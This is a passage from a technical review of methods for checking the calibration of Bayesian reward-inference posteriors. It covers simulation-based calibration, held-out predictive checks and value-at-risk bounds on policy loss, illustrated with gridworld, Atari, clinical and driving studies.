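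Policy loss also produces ties, because a policy can be optimal, and so have zero loss, under several rewards. Modrák and colleagues break ties at random. If the loss is zero under the true reward and under four of the nine samples, the rank is drawn uniformly from 0 to 4. Without this rule, every such world would get rank 0, and a correct learner would appear to fail.

### Detecting a learner that ignores the data

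As with coverage tests, a learner that returns the prior passes SBC for every quantity that depends only on the reward. Modrák and colleagues showed that this weakness, which many researchers had thought unavoidable, disappears if the ranked quantity also depends on the data.

They recommend ranking rewards by the likelihood, P(D | R). The true reward generated the demonstrations, so it tends to give them a higher probability than an unrelated draw from the prior. If a learner ignores the demonstrations and samples from the prior, the true reward will therefore rank high too often.

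In the earlier example with one noisy measurement y of an unknown μ, if the learner returns the prior, a sample has a lower likelihood than the true μ about 70% of the time instead of 50%. With nine samples, the average rank rises from 4.5 to 6.3. Over 20 simulated data sets, the standard error of the average is about 0.6, so even a test this small would probably reveal the fault.

In an experiment with two parameters and three data points, Modrák and colleagues detected a learner that returned the prior after a handful of simulations. Detecting a learner that ignored one of the three points took about 20 simulations. When the learner ignored one of 20 points, ranking the overall likelihood still showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, but ranking the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the fault relatively quickly. Testers of reward inference could likewise rank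 the likelihood of each demonstration separately to help catch an indexing error that drops one of them.

In the 8×8 gridworlds, for example, ranking only the rewards could not have told a good posterior from the prior.

Modrák and colleagues also prove that the ratio of the correct posterior density to the reported one would reveal any error. This ratio is not a practical test because computing it requires the correct posterior, but it explains why the likelihood, which is a large part of the ratio, works well.

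### Correlated samples and the cost of planning

The uniform-rank argument requires independent samples, but neighbouring MCMC samples are similar because each step starts from the previous one. The true value therefore falls below or above all the samples too often, which produces spikes at the ends of the histogram. These spikes look like overconfidence even if the sampler is correct.

The usual remedy is thinning, which means keeping only every k-th sample. Talts and colleagues choose k from the effective sample size:

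N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ_t ρ_t)

Here N is the number of samples and ρ_t is the correlation between samples t steps apart. If 10,000 samples have an effective size of 500, the experimenter keeps every twentieth. When ranking several quantities, the experimenter should use the smallest effective size to choose k. Spikes that remain after thinning are strong evidence that the sampler isn't exploring the posterior properly.

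The main obstacle for reward inference is computing time. A standard sampler must solve a planning problem for every reward it proposes, as *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. A test with 1,000 worlds and 10,000 proposals in each therefore requires solving 10 million planning problems. On one processor, this takes under three hours at a millisecond per problem, which might be possible in a small gridworld, but almost four months at one second per problem. The worlds are independent, so many processors can share the work.

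ValueWalk avoids most of this cost because it samples action values instead of rewards. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula for converting a prior on rewards into a prior on action values:

p_Q(Q) = p_R((I − γP)Q) × det(I − γP)

P contains the probabilities of moving from one state–action pair to the next, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant corrects for how the conversion stretches or shrinks regions of the space. A program that left it out could run normally and still sample from the wrong posterior. SBC is well suited to finding such mistakes.

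Some planning is still required. Simulating the demonstrations means solving one planning problem per world, and ranking policy loss means solving another for the true reward and for each sample, or 10,000 in the example above. Bajgar and colleagues had to use planning to convert sampled rewards to action values in one of their gridworld experiments, and they say this takes a great deal of computation and is unsuitable for larger environments.

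Learning from preferences takes less computation. Brown and colleagues reported five minutes per posterior, so 1,000 simulated sets of preferences would take about three and a half days on one laptop.

### Testing inference near the observed demonstrations

Ordinary SBC averages over every reward the prior allows. Someone who has already collected demonstrations from one person cares more about whether inference works for rewards that could plausibly explain them. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior SBC*, adapt the test to this case:

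1. Run the learner on the real demonstrations and draw a reward R′ from the resulting posterior.
2. Simulate new demonstrations from R′.
3. Run the learner again on the real and simulated demonstrations together.
4. Find the rank of R′ among the new posterior samples, and repeat with other draws of R′.

The ranks should again be uniform because, under Bayes' rule, the posterior from one set of data can serve as the prior for the next. The second run must still include the real demonstrations. Otherwise the learner would start from the original prior, while R′ came from the posterior, and even exact inference would fail the test.

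Ordinary and posterior SBC can disagree in either direction. Säilynoja and colleagues tested two mathematically equivalent ways of writing a model with 50 groups of observations. After 500 simulations, ordinary SBC showed no problem with either. Posterior SBC, run on two data sets, showed clear faults in one version on the first data set and in the other version on the second, because the sampler performed poorly with a different version each time. Averaging over the whole prior had hidden these faults.

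In a model of hare and lynx populations, ordinary SBC suggested a fault that posterior SBC did not find near the historical data. The prior allowed many unrealistic populations, for which inference was slow and unreliable. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours to run 250 simulations, while posterior SBC ran 500 in 2.5 hours. Something similar could happen in reward inference if a broad prior includes many rewards that no plausible demonstrator would have.

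Posterior SBC can still miss faults that cancel out or affect only a small part of the posterior. It also needs to rank a data-dependent quantity such as the likelihood, because a learner that returns the prior in both runs would again produce uniform ranks for the rewards alone.

### Widening a posterior that is too narrow

The simulations used for SBC can also help to correct a posterior. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, stretch the samples around their mean by a constant factor. They compute a z-score for each simulated data set:

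z = (posterior mean − true value) / posterior standard deviation

If the posterior is correct, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 3, the posterior is too narrow relative to its errors, and the method moves every sample to three times its original distance from the posterior mean. Cai and colleagues also searched for the factor that gives intervals of a chosen level the right coverage. The two methods produced similar factors, but the z-score method needs no search and gives a single factor for all levels.

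They tested both on a Gaussian posterior deliberately made three times too narrow. The z-scores gave a widening factor of 3.08, and the adjusted 90% intervals had 90.9% coverage. In a second test, on a variational posterior for the average effect of a coaching programme across eight schools, the factor was about 2.5. Comparison with an accurate sampler showed that doubling the width would have matched the width of the correct posterior. The extra widening compensated for posteriors centred in the wrong place.

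The eight-schools result matters for reward learning because stretching a posterior can restore its coverage without making it accurate. For example, widening AVRIL's gridworld posteriors would raise their coverage but leave their inaccurate means unchanged, so the policy that maximises expected return would still do worse than acting at random.

The correction also applies to only one quantity at a time. Widening each state's reward interval separately doesn't correct the correlations between states, so it may not give correct intervals for a policy's return. An experimenter who needs those intervals should recalibrate the return itself. Even then, coverage is correct only on average over the prior, and a single widening factor will be too large for some data sets and too small for others.

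Some earlier work chose the factor using rewards drawn from the posterior, as in posterior SBC, but ran inference on the simulated data alone. This can make a correct posterior biased and overconfident, as Cai and colleagues show in the example with one noisy measurement. For y = 1, the correct posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, and recalibration changes these to 0.75 and 0.61.

### Published uses in reward and choice models

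A literature search found no study that applies SBC to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The closest is the gridworld coverage test by Bajgar and colleagues, and ranks could be computed from its posteriors with little extra work. However, with 100 worlds, one state per world and 10 possible ranks, calibrated posteriors would give each rank an expected count of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so SBC would detect only large errors.

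*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) applies SBC to a closely related model of choice. The simulated agent is Boltzmann-rational, with expected utility in place of Q and a coefficient α in place of β. The learner infers the agent's utilities, its beliefs about which outcomes are likely, and α. Helzner's online report describes a design with 25 decision problems of two to five options each, 999 simulated data sets, and 999 thinned samples from each posterior.

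Tests at the 5% level rejected uniformity for none of the 18 parameters. In an extended model that added 25 choices between gambles with known probabilities, they rejected it for one parameter. Chance alone would produce about one rejection in 18 tests, so the results give no sign of a fault in the computation.

The choices nevertheless revealed little about the agent's utilities or beliefs, because different combinations of the two can produce almost the same expected utilities and hence almost the same choices. Adding the gambles narrowed the utility intervals by less than 1%. When data reveal little, the correct posterior is wide and its ranks are still uniform. The online report therefore errs in treating a humped histogram as the typical sign of weak data, a mistake the later paper avoids. Because Helzner ranked only parameters, SBC alone could not rule out a learner that ignored the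 choices. The evidence against such a learner comes from a separate test, in which the estimates of α tracked the true values.

Cognitive scientists also check calibration in models of how people make decisions over time. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, 2026) trained one neural network to infer parameters such as how fast a person gathers evidence. Its average calibration error over 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the models was 0.021, where 0 is perfect. The network's posteriors were miscalibrated for a type of model it hadn't been trained on, and further training improved them. These results don't directly support any method of reward inference, because the parameters describe how a person reaches a decision rather than what the person values.

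SBC tests only whether the posterior is computed correctly under the assumed model, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour can pass even if no real person behaves that way. For example, the posteriors from Huang and colleagues' network were well calibrated in simulation. But when they fitted one of the decision models to data from 72 people judging whether statements were true, the fitted model tended to underestimate response times, with an average error of 110 milliseconds across the quantiles they compared. They suggest that the decision model may be responsible, not the network.

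## Predictive checks on held-out demonstrations

Researchers can't run coverage tests or SBC on a real person's demonstrations, because both need the ground-truth reward. They can, however, observe what the person does next. A posterior predictive check simulates behaviour from the reward posterior and compares it with real behaviour. In the most reliable version, the experimenter sets some demonstrations aside before fitting:

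1. Split the demonstrations into a fitting set D and a held-out set y.
2. Compute the reward posterior from D alone.
3. Draw a reward from the posterior and simulate the assumed demonstrator acting on it. This gives a replicate, y_rep, of the same size as y.
4. Calculate a discrepancy d, a number that summarises some feature of behaviour, for both y_rep and y.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and record how often the replicate's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the held-out data.

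The share in step 5 estimates the predictive p-value:

p = P(d(y_rep) ≥ d(y) | D, y)

A p-value near 0 or 1 means the held-out behaviour would be unusual if the model were correct. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) proves that, for a class of discrepancies and with enough data, a correct model gives p-values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A tester who rejects models with p below 0.05 will then reject a correct one about 5% of the time.

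The discrepancy can also depend on the sampled reward R. For example, −log P(y | R) is large when R makes the behaviour y improbable. The tester calculates such a discrepancy for both the replicate and the held-out data under the same R.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the held-out set contains 200 steps. For each state the demonstrator visited, the experimenter marks the action with the highest value under the posterior mean reward. The discrepancy is the number of steps on which the demonstrator took the marked action. Each replicate uses the same 200 states.

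Let q be the probability of taking a marked action under one sampled reward, and suppose it has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.03 across the posterior. The replicates then contain 176 marked actions on average, with variance

200 × E[q(1 − q)] + 200² × Var(q) ≈ 21 + 36 = 57

The first term comes from chance in the individual choices and the second from uncertainty about the reward. The standard deviation is about 7.5. If the real demonstrator took the marked action only 158 times, about 1% of replicates have a count that low, which is fairly strong evidence of a mismatch.

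With a single reward estimate instead of a posterior, the second term disappears, and only about 0.02% of replicates would have a count that low. With a posterior twice as wide, about 9% would. A very wide posterior therefore passes this check more easily, just as wide intervals more easily contain the true reward.

### Why reusing the fitting data is too lenient

Many published checks compare the replicates with the same data used to fit the posterior, so the replicates resemble the data even if the model is wrong.

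The earlier example with one noisy measurement y of an unknown μ shows how large the effect can be. The posterior for μ is centred at y/2, so replicate measurements have mean y/2 and standard deviation 1.22. A tester who rejects the model when fewer than 5% of replicates are at least as high as y would reject a correct model only 0.2% of the time. If the tester instead compares the replicates with a held-out second measurement of the same μ, the rate is 5%, averaged over the prior.

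A test that rarely rejects correct models also tends to miss wrong ones. Moran and colleagues fitted a regression with 100 unknown coefficients to 50 observations. With a very wide prior on the coefficients, the model fitted the noise and predicted new data badly. The held-out check rejected this model, but the check on the fitting data did not. A reward network with many weights and few demonstrations could overfit in the same way. Li and Huggins likewise warn in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) that p-values computed on the fitting data cluster away from 0 and 1, and so fail to reveal misspecification.

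One remedy is to simulate many data sets, refit the model to each, and use the results to correct the p-value. This takes a lot of computation when every fit involves planning, and it restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the test's ability to detect errors. In one setting that Moran and colleagues analyse, the held-out check is certain to reject a wrong model in the limit of unlimited data, while the corrected checks still fail to reject it.

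### Choosing what to hold out

Neighbouring steps in a trajectory are often similar, so a random split of steps leaves near-copies of the fitting data in the held-out set. Holding out whole trajectories is safer. Some data have no natural split like this. The seismic measurements that Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) use in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, for example, depend on one another across space and time.

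If the held-out trajectories come from new people, the replicates must also include differences between people. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, use a model with a hidden variable for each observation, comparable to a separate reward for each person. In 500 simulated data sets, drawing new hidden variables from the correct prior gave roughly uniform p-values. Reusing the values inferred for the observations already seen did not, even though the model was correct, because the reused values left out the variation from one sample to another.

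### Discrepancies for behaviour

The choice of discrepancy determines which faults a check can detect. Overall action frequencies are easy to calculate but can hide errors that cancel. For example, suppose half the choices in a task are easy, with one action worth 2 more than the other, and half are hard, with a gap of 1. At β = 2, a Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes on 2% of the easy choices and 12% of the hard ones. Someone who makes mistakes on 7% of both has the same overall error rate, so the mismatch appears only when error rates are calculated separately for easy and hard choices.

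Changes over time can reveal learning or fatigue. In the illustrative example, 86 of the 158 marked actions might fall in the first 100 steps and 72 in the last 100. If the two halves contain similar states, the difference between their counts averages zero across replicates, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so a drop of 14 is about three standard deviations. This is stronger evidence than the total count gave, because both halves of a replicate come from the same sampled reward, so uncertainty about that reward largely cancels.

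*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes a change of this kind in mice exploring a labyrinth. The method models an animal as switching between several reward functions, and it predicted behaviour better than a method in which the reward changes smoothly. Among mice with free access to water, an "exploring" reward dominated early in each trial, and a "tired" reward that led them back to the entrance usually became dominant later. No posterior over a single fixed reward can reproduce such a switch, even if the posterior is very wide.

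Checking path lengths requires a simulation in which the simulated demonstrator chooses its own route instead of responding to the states the person visited. The two kinds of simulation can give very different results. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a task in which the better of two options changes partway through. A simulated learner made the choices in place of a person. A model that mostly repeated earlier choices predicted the learner's next choice better than a model that switched after a loss, because the learner also tended to repeat its choices. But when the repeating model had to generate choices by itself, it failed to reproduce the basic pattern of behaviour.

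The more discrepancies a tester tries, the more likely a correct model is to fail at least one by chance. With five independent discrepancies and a 5% threshold for each, that probability is 23%, so it helps to choose the main discrepancies before looking at the held-out data.

### Held-out log-likelihood

Papers on reward learning more often report a single score for held-out actions:

(1/n) Σ_i log p(a_i | s_i, D)

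The probability p(a | s, D) is the average, over posterior samples, of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. A perfect prediction scores 0, and guessing uniformly among k actions scores −log k. The score penalises confident mistakes heavily. A demonstrated action that the model gave a probability of one in a million contributes −13.8.

The score is useful for comparing methods on the same data but hard to interpret on its own. If the person chooses partly at random, even a perfect model scores below 0. For two actions whose values differ by 1, with β = 2, the best possible average score is −0.37. With a real person, nobody knows the best possible score, which is why Wilson and Collins consider average likelihood of limited value as an absolute measure of fit.

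A predictive check that uses the negative log-likelihood as its discrepancy partly solves this problem, because the replicates show what score to expect if the model is correct. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use this approach to judge whether a language model suits a task. In reward learning, if the held-out actions are less probable than the replicates, this suggests that the model is poor or that the demonstrator is noisier than the learner assumed. If they are more probable, this suggests that the assumed β is too low.

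A good score is also weak evidence about the width of the reward posterior. Suppose one posterior implies that the person takes action A in some state with probability 0.75. Another gives equal weight to two rewards, one under which that probability is 0.5 and one under which it is 1. Both predict A with probability 0.75 on any single step, so they get the same score. But the chance of seeing A on ten visits in a row is 6% under the first posterior and 50% under the second. A joint score for all ten actions would distinguish them, as would a check that counts how often the person takes A.

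### QVIRL beyond gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues report held-out scores for four larger environments. For Lunar Lander and Highway, a simulated driving task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and generated 1,000 trajectories in each, with β = 3 for Lunar Lander and β = 5 for Highway. They reserved 100 trajectories for testing and averaged the results over 10 runs.

QVIRL predicted the held-out actions well after a single demonstration. The other methods overfitted at first and became competitive with more data. The paper plots these scores without giving exact values.

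For the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, the methods learned from 20 trajectories and predicted the actions in five others. The comparison included two methods that don't return a reward posterior: behaviour cloning, which learns to copy the expert's actions directly, and IQ-Learn, which learns a single estimate of the action values.

| Method | Pong: game score | Pong: held-out log-likelihood | Space Invaders: game score | Space Invaders: held-out log-likelihood |
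|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

QVIRL has the best log-likelihood in both games, but the comparison favours it. Its probabilities average over uncertainty in the action values, which makes them less extreme and reduces the penalty for mistakes. The other three methods' probabilities come from point estimates. A fairer test would soften these too, for example by tuning one temperature setting on separate demonstrations.

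The absolute scores are poor. If they are averages per action, as in the plots for the other environments, every method in the table does worse than uniform guessing among the six actions available in each game, which would score −1.79. QVIRL's score in Pong would then correspond to a typical probability of 12% for the expert's action, compared with 17% for guessing. One possible reason is that many actions in these games hardly affect the result. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses almost at random among them, so a model that assigns high probability to one will often be wrong.

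This would also explain why the methods rank differently on prediction than on play. In Pong, AVRIL predicted the expert's actions better than behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn did, yet it played far worse. The results suggest that QVIRL is less overconfident about actions than the other methods, but they don't show whether its reward intervals have the right coverage in these games. They also don't show how well QVIRL would predict a person, because the demonstrators were simulated and QVIRL had the correct β.

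### Checks on clinical and human data

Medical records allow tests on real decisions, but published studies usually measure how often a learned policy agrees with clinicians, not whether a reward posterior predicts the right spread of behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) applied Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to intensive-care records and inferred seven weights that trade off goals such as stable vital signs and less time on a ventilator. According to a review, *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), the resulting policy agreed with clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a baseline policy.

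High agreement is easy to achieve in these data. The records have one step every 10 minutes, and the study included only patients who spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, so each patient has at least 144 steps. A rule that always continues the current treatment would disagree with the clinicians only when the treatment changes. For a patient taken off the ventilator once, it would agree on more than 99% of steps. Agreement at the steps where treatment changes would be a more informative discrepancy measure.

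Yu and colleagues also conclude that clinicians give more weight to stable vital signs than to oxygen levels. The agreement figures don't support this conclusion, since the baseline did equally well without the inferred weights.

*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) used records from 17,898 sepsis patients and held out 20% of the data. On that 20%, the learned policy chose among five dose ranges and matched the clinicians' choice about 80% of the time. This result needs to be compared with a simple rule, such as always choosing the most common dose range. The method produces a single policy, so the result doesn't test whether a posterior is calibrated.

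Psychologists run fuller predictive checks on models of human choice. These models usually infer how people learn from known payoffs rather than what people value, but many contain a choice rule like the Boltzmann one. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* (2025) simulated 8,000 data sets for each participant in a task with two successive choices. The simulations reproduced the main patterns but underestimated how often people repeated a choice. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* (2026) also used 8,000 simulations per person. Its model reproduced how often people chose the best option but slightly overestimated how often they switched.

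Both models therefore slightly underpredicted how often people repeated themselves. Both checks used data from the fitting stage, so a held-out check might have found a larger mismatch. If people also repeat actions out of habit when they demonstrate a task, a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices could mistake the habit for a preference.

The choice of summary statistic also affects which errors a predictive check can detect. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (2024) compared the rewards participants earned with the average from simulations of each participant, and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.96 across three experiments. The simulations distinguished successful participants from unsuccessful ones, but the correlations would be just as high if every simulated participant earned 10 points too few. *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement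 learning?* (2025) used a more detailed comparison for its 74 participants. It simulated their learning curves and their responses to a partner's actions and rewards, repeating the simulations 500 times to measure the variation.

A literature search found no study that ran this kind of held-out predictive check on a reward posterior learned from human demonstrations of driving, medical treatment or any other task.

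### Interpreting a failed check

A failed check doesn't identify the cause. In the illustrative example, the count of 158 marked actions might be lower than predicted because the assumed β is too high, the demonstrator got tired, or the sampler never reached the right rewards. Running SBC with the same prior, likelihood and program can help separate these explanations. If the ranks are uniform, the computation is probably sound and the model is the more likely cause. Posterior SBC is more relevant if the computation might fail only near the observed demonstrations.

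The pattern of failures can also suggest their cause. An error rate that rises over time suggests demonstrator fatigue, while errors concentrated in a few states might mean that the reward model lacks a feature that matters there. These explanations remain hypotheses until the researcher changes the model and tests it on demonstrations that played no part in the change.

### Predicting behaviour without recovering the reward

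A wrong reward can pass this check. Suppose a person can press button X, which leads to room A, or button Y, which leads to room B. Under reward 1, the person values being in room A. Under reward 2, the person likes pressing X and doesn't care about the rooms. If X is worth 1 more than Y under both rewards, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 presses X 88% of the time under either one. Held-out demonstrations from this environment can't distinguish the two rewards, however many there are. But if someone swaps the wires so that X leads to room B and Y leads to room A, Y becomes the better choice under reward 1, while X is still better under reward 2.

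AVRIL shows the same gap between behaviour and reward in practice. In the 3×3 gridworld, its reward intervals were far too narrow, but its action predictions were still consistent with the demonstrations. In the 8×8 worlds, Bajgar and colleagues measured each method's distance from the sampled reference posterior. AVRIL's reward distributions were 3.5 times as far from it as QVIRL's, but its predicted action probabilities were only 1.2 times as far. A test based on actions alone would have greatly understated the difference between the methods.

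Mandyam and colleagues give another example from a 5×5 gridworld. An agent following the posterior mean would still have reached the goal, but the estimated rewards were wrong in some other states. Those errors could matter if the goal moved or a wall blocked the usual route.

Measurements other than behaviour can provide some independent evidence. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena and compared them with dopamine levels in the brain. Average inferred reward and average dopamine had a correlation of about 0.3, which suggests that the inferred rewards reflect something real. However, this correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and dopamine is an imperfect measure of reward.

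A more direct test is to collect new demonstrations after changing the environment's dynamics. The tester keeps the reward posterior, recalculates the action values under the new dynamics, and runs the predictive check again. In the two-button example, one press of Y after the swap is 7.4 times as probable under reward 1 as under reward 2, and two presses are 55 times as probable. This test can also reveal overconfidence that the check could not detect in the original environment. A posterior that had wrongly ruled out reward 1 would predict mostly X and fail, while one that gave both rewards equal weight would allow for either result.

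This is only a partial answer, because each change separates only those rewards that would lead to different behaviour after it. The person must also know about the change. Someone who values room A but hasn't heard about the new wiring will keep pressing X, which looks like evidence for reward 2. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) address this problem by inferring the demonstrator's reward together with their beliefs about the environment. They point out that a high reward and an overoptimistic belief can make the same action attractive, so the learner needs a prior on how accurate the beliefs are. That prior reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. Telling the demonstrator about the new wiring, and letting them practise with it before recording, would reduce the uncertainty about their beliefs.

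## Upper bounds on policy loss and how often they hold

Anyone who plans to use a learned policy needs to know how much worse it might perform than the best policy under the demonstrator's true reward. Predictive checks can't settle this, but a high quantile of the policy's losses under rewards sampled from the posterior serves as an upper bound on this loss. Financial analysts call such a quantile the value at risk (VaR).

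Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this bound and counted how often it held. Their algorithm works for any policy, including one written by hand:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior with MCMC.
2. Compute the policy's loss under each sampled reward.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the k-th smallest loss, where k is given by the formula below.

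k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

Here α is the chosen quantile, and z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution. The brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 samples, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, z is 1.645 and

k = ⌈950 + 11.34 − 0.5⌉ = 961

The bound is therefore the 961st smallest loss. The 950th would fall below the posterior's 0.95 quantile about half the time, because the number of samples below that quantile varies from run to run, with mean 950 and standard deviation 6.9. Moving up 11 places allows for this variation. The formula is a slight approximation. The 961st loss reaches the quantile 94% of the time by the exact binomial calculation, and the 962nd does so 96% of the time.

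### What α and δ mean

The quantile level α is a degree of belief. If α = 0.95, the posterior assigns 95% probability to losses at or below the quantile. The confidence level 1 − δ covers only the error from using a finite number of samples. It is the probability that the returned loss is at least as high as the posterior's α-quantile.

Suppose a faulty posterior has a 0.95 quantile of 0.2 for policy loss, but the true loss exceeds 0.2 in 40% of trials. A million samples from the posterior would estimate that quantile almost exactly, but the bound would still fail in 40% of trials.

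The 1 − δ figure also assumes independent samples. If 1,000 correlated MCMC samples carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the number of losses below the quantile has a standard deviation of 22 instead of 6.9. The 961st smallest loss then reaches the quantile less than 70% of the time.

If the prior, model and computation are all correct and the policy wasn't fitted to the samples, the rank argument behind SBC implies that the true loss is no higher than the 961st sampled loss with probability at least 961/1001, or 96.0%. For the 950th loss the figure is 94.9%, so using the 961st to allow for sampling error adds only about one percentage point of coverage. These probabilities are averages over the prior and don't guarantee the same coverage for one person's reward.

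### Tests with perfect demonstrations

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random 9×9 gridworlds. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and the learner inferred a reward weight for each type. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The researchers drew the true weights uniformly from all sets whose absolute values sum to 1, which matched the learner's uniform prior. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy for 100 steps per demonstration, and the learner assumed a rationality coefficient β of 100 (written c in the paper).

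They ran MCMC for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth sample after that, which left about 495. By the formula, the 0.95 bound is the 478th smallest loss and the 0.99 bound is the second largest. With exact inference, the bounds should hold in at least 96.4% and 99.6% of trials, respectively.

In one experiment, the policy came from the Projection algorithm, an earlier method that imitates how often the demonstrator encounters each feature. The comparison was Syed and Schapire's 2008 bound, which uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far an average of random quantities is likely to be from its expected value. The middle columns show how far each bound was above the true loss on average.

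| Bound | Excess after 1 demonstration | After 5 | After 9 | Average share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99 VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The 98% figure is compatible with correct inference, since 200 trials give a standard error of a little over one percentage point. The test of the 0.99 bound is too small to confirm a failure rate of 1%, because even with no failures in 200 trials, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

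Some of the bounds also held trivially, because a policy that is optimal under the true reward has zero loss and the bound is never negative. This happens more often as demonstrations accumulate and the policy improves. The learner's model was also slightly conservative, because even β = 100 allows for occasional mistakes and this demonstrator made none. The researchers also removed repeated state–action pairs from the demonstrations because they had found that frequent pairs could distort the likelihood. Under the Boltzmann model, removing them discards evidence and tends to widen the posterior.

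A further experiment used worse policies, made by taking the optimal policy for the true reward and replacing its action with a non-optimal one in up to 64 of the 81 states. With one demonstration, accuracy fell as the number of non-optimal actions grew, except for the 0.99 bound. With nine demonstrations, accuracy also tended to fall but stayed above 95%.

Even an exact posterior could fall short of its nominal level in this experiment, so this drop doesn't show that the posterior was wrong. The researchers used the true reward to choose the bad actions, so the true loss was no longer interchangeable with the sampled losses. An action that is bad under the true reward may be good under some of the sampled ones, which lowers the sampled losses. The case with no bad actions is uninformative for the same reason, since the true loss is then always zero.

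### How tight the bounds are

The Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.95 VaR bound after one demonstration. Its values in the table are uninformative because they exceed the largest possible policy loss. Each cell has a single terrain type and the absolute weights sum to 1, so two policies can differ by at most 1 in reward per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, policy loss therefore cannot exceed 10. The Hoeffding-style bound falls below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations.

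The Hoeffding-style bound holds with its stated probability for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and it needs neither a prior nor a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The VaR bound is much tighter because it relies on both.

Brown and Niekum also derived a simpler baseline from feature counts, meaning the discounted number of times a policy encounters each feature. If w_i is the weight of feature i, and μ*_i and μ_i are the demonstrator's and the policy's counts, an optimal demonstrator implies that

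policy loss = Σ_i w_i(μ*_i − μ_i) ≤ max_i |μ*_i − μ_i|

The inequality holds because the worst possible reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest difference. This worst-case bound held in every trial of the main experiment, but the VaR bounds were often four times tighter. The worst-case guarantee also requires the demonstrator's exact feature counts, which the learner can only estimate.

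A simulated driving task shows how this pessimism can mislead. The learner saw one demonstration of a car that changed lanes at random but never crashed or left the road. It then had to rank three policies, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95 VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
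| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last, because that policy drives mostly in the right lane, which differs more from the demonstration than occasional collisions do. The VaR bound gives the right order. This is good evidence that it can help choose between policies, but the task had no ground-truth reward, so nobody could check whether the bounds held.

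The bound can also guide changes to a policy. In a small navigation task with one demonstration, Brown and Niekum changed one action at a time, always making the change that most reduced the 0.99 VaR. The resulting policy avoided a type of terrain that the demonstrator had also avoided, and which could have been much worse than the most likely reward implied. Because this search fits the policy to the sampled rewards, the user should recompute the final bound with fresh samples.

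### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

In another test on 200 gridworlds, the demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Brown and Niekum varied the β the learner assumed. With values from 1 to 10, the 0.95 VaR bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. At β = 50, the bound was often below the true loss, because the learner treated random actions as deliberate choices.

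A user could easily make this mistake. Earlier studies of expert demonstrations had used values of β between 25 and 500, so 50 was not extreme. The bounds also get tighter as β rises, and without the true reward a user can't tell whether a tight bound reflects good evidence or overconfidence. The sampling confidence 1 − δ doesn't reveal the mistake, since it stays at 95% whatever β the learner assumes.

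Brown and Niekum left the tuning of β to future work. Their results suggest choosing a low value when in doubt, although this loosens the bound. They don't show that 1 to 10 is a safe range in other tasks, because the effect of β depends on the reward scale and on the kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes.

### Deciding when a robot has enough demonstrations

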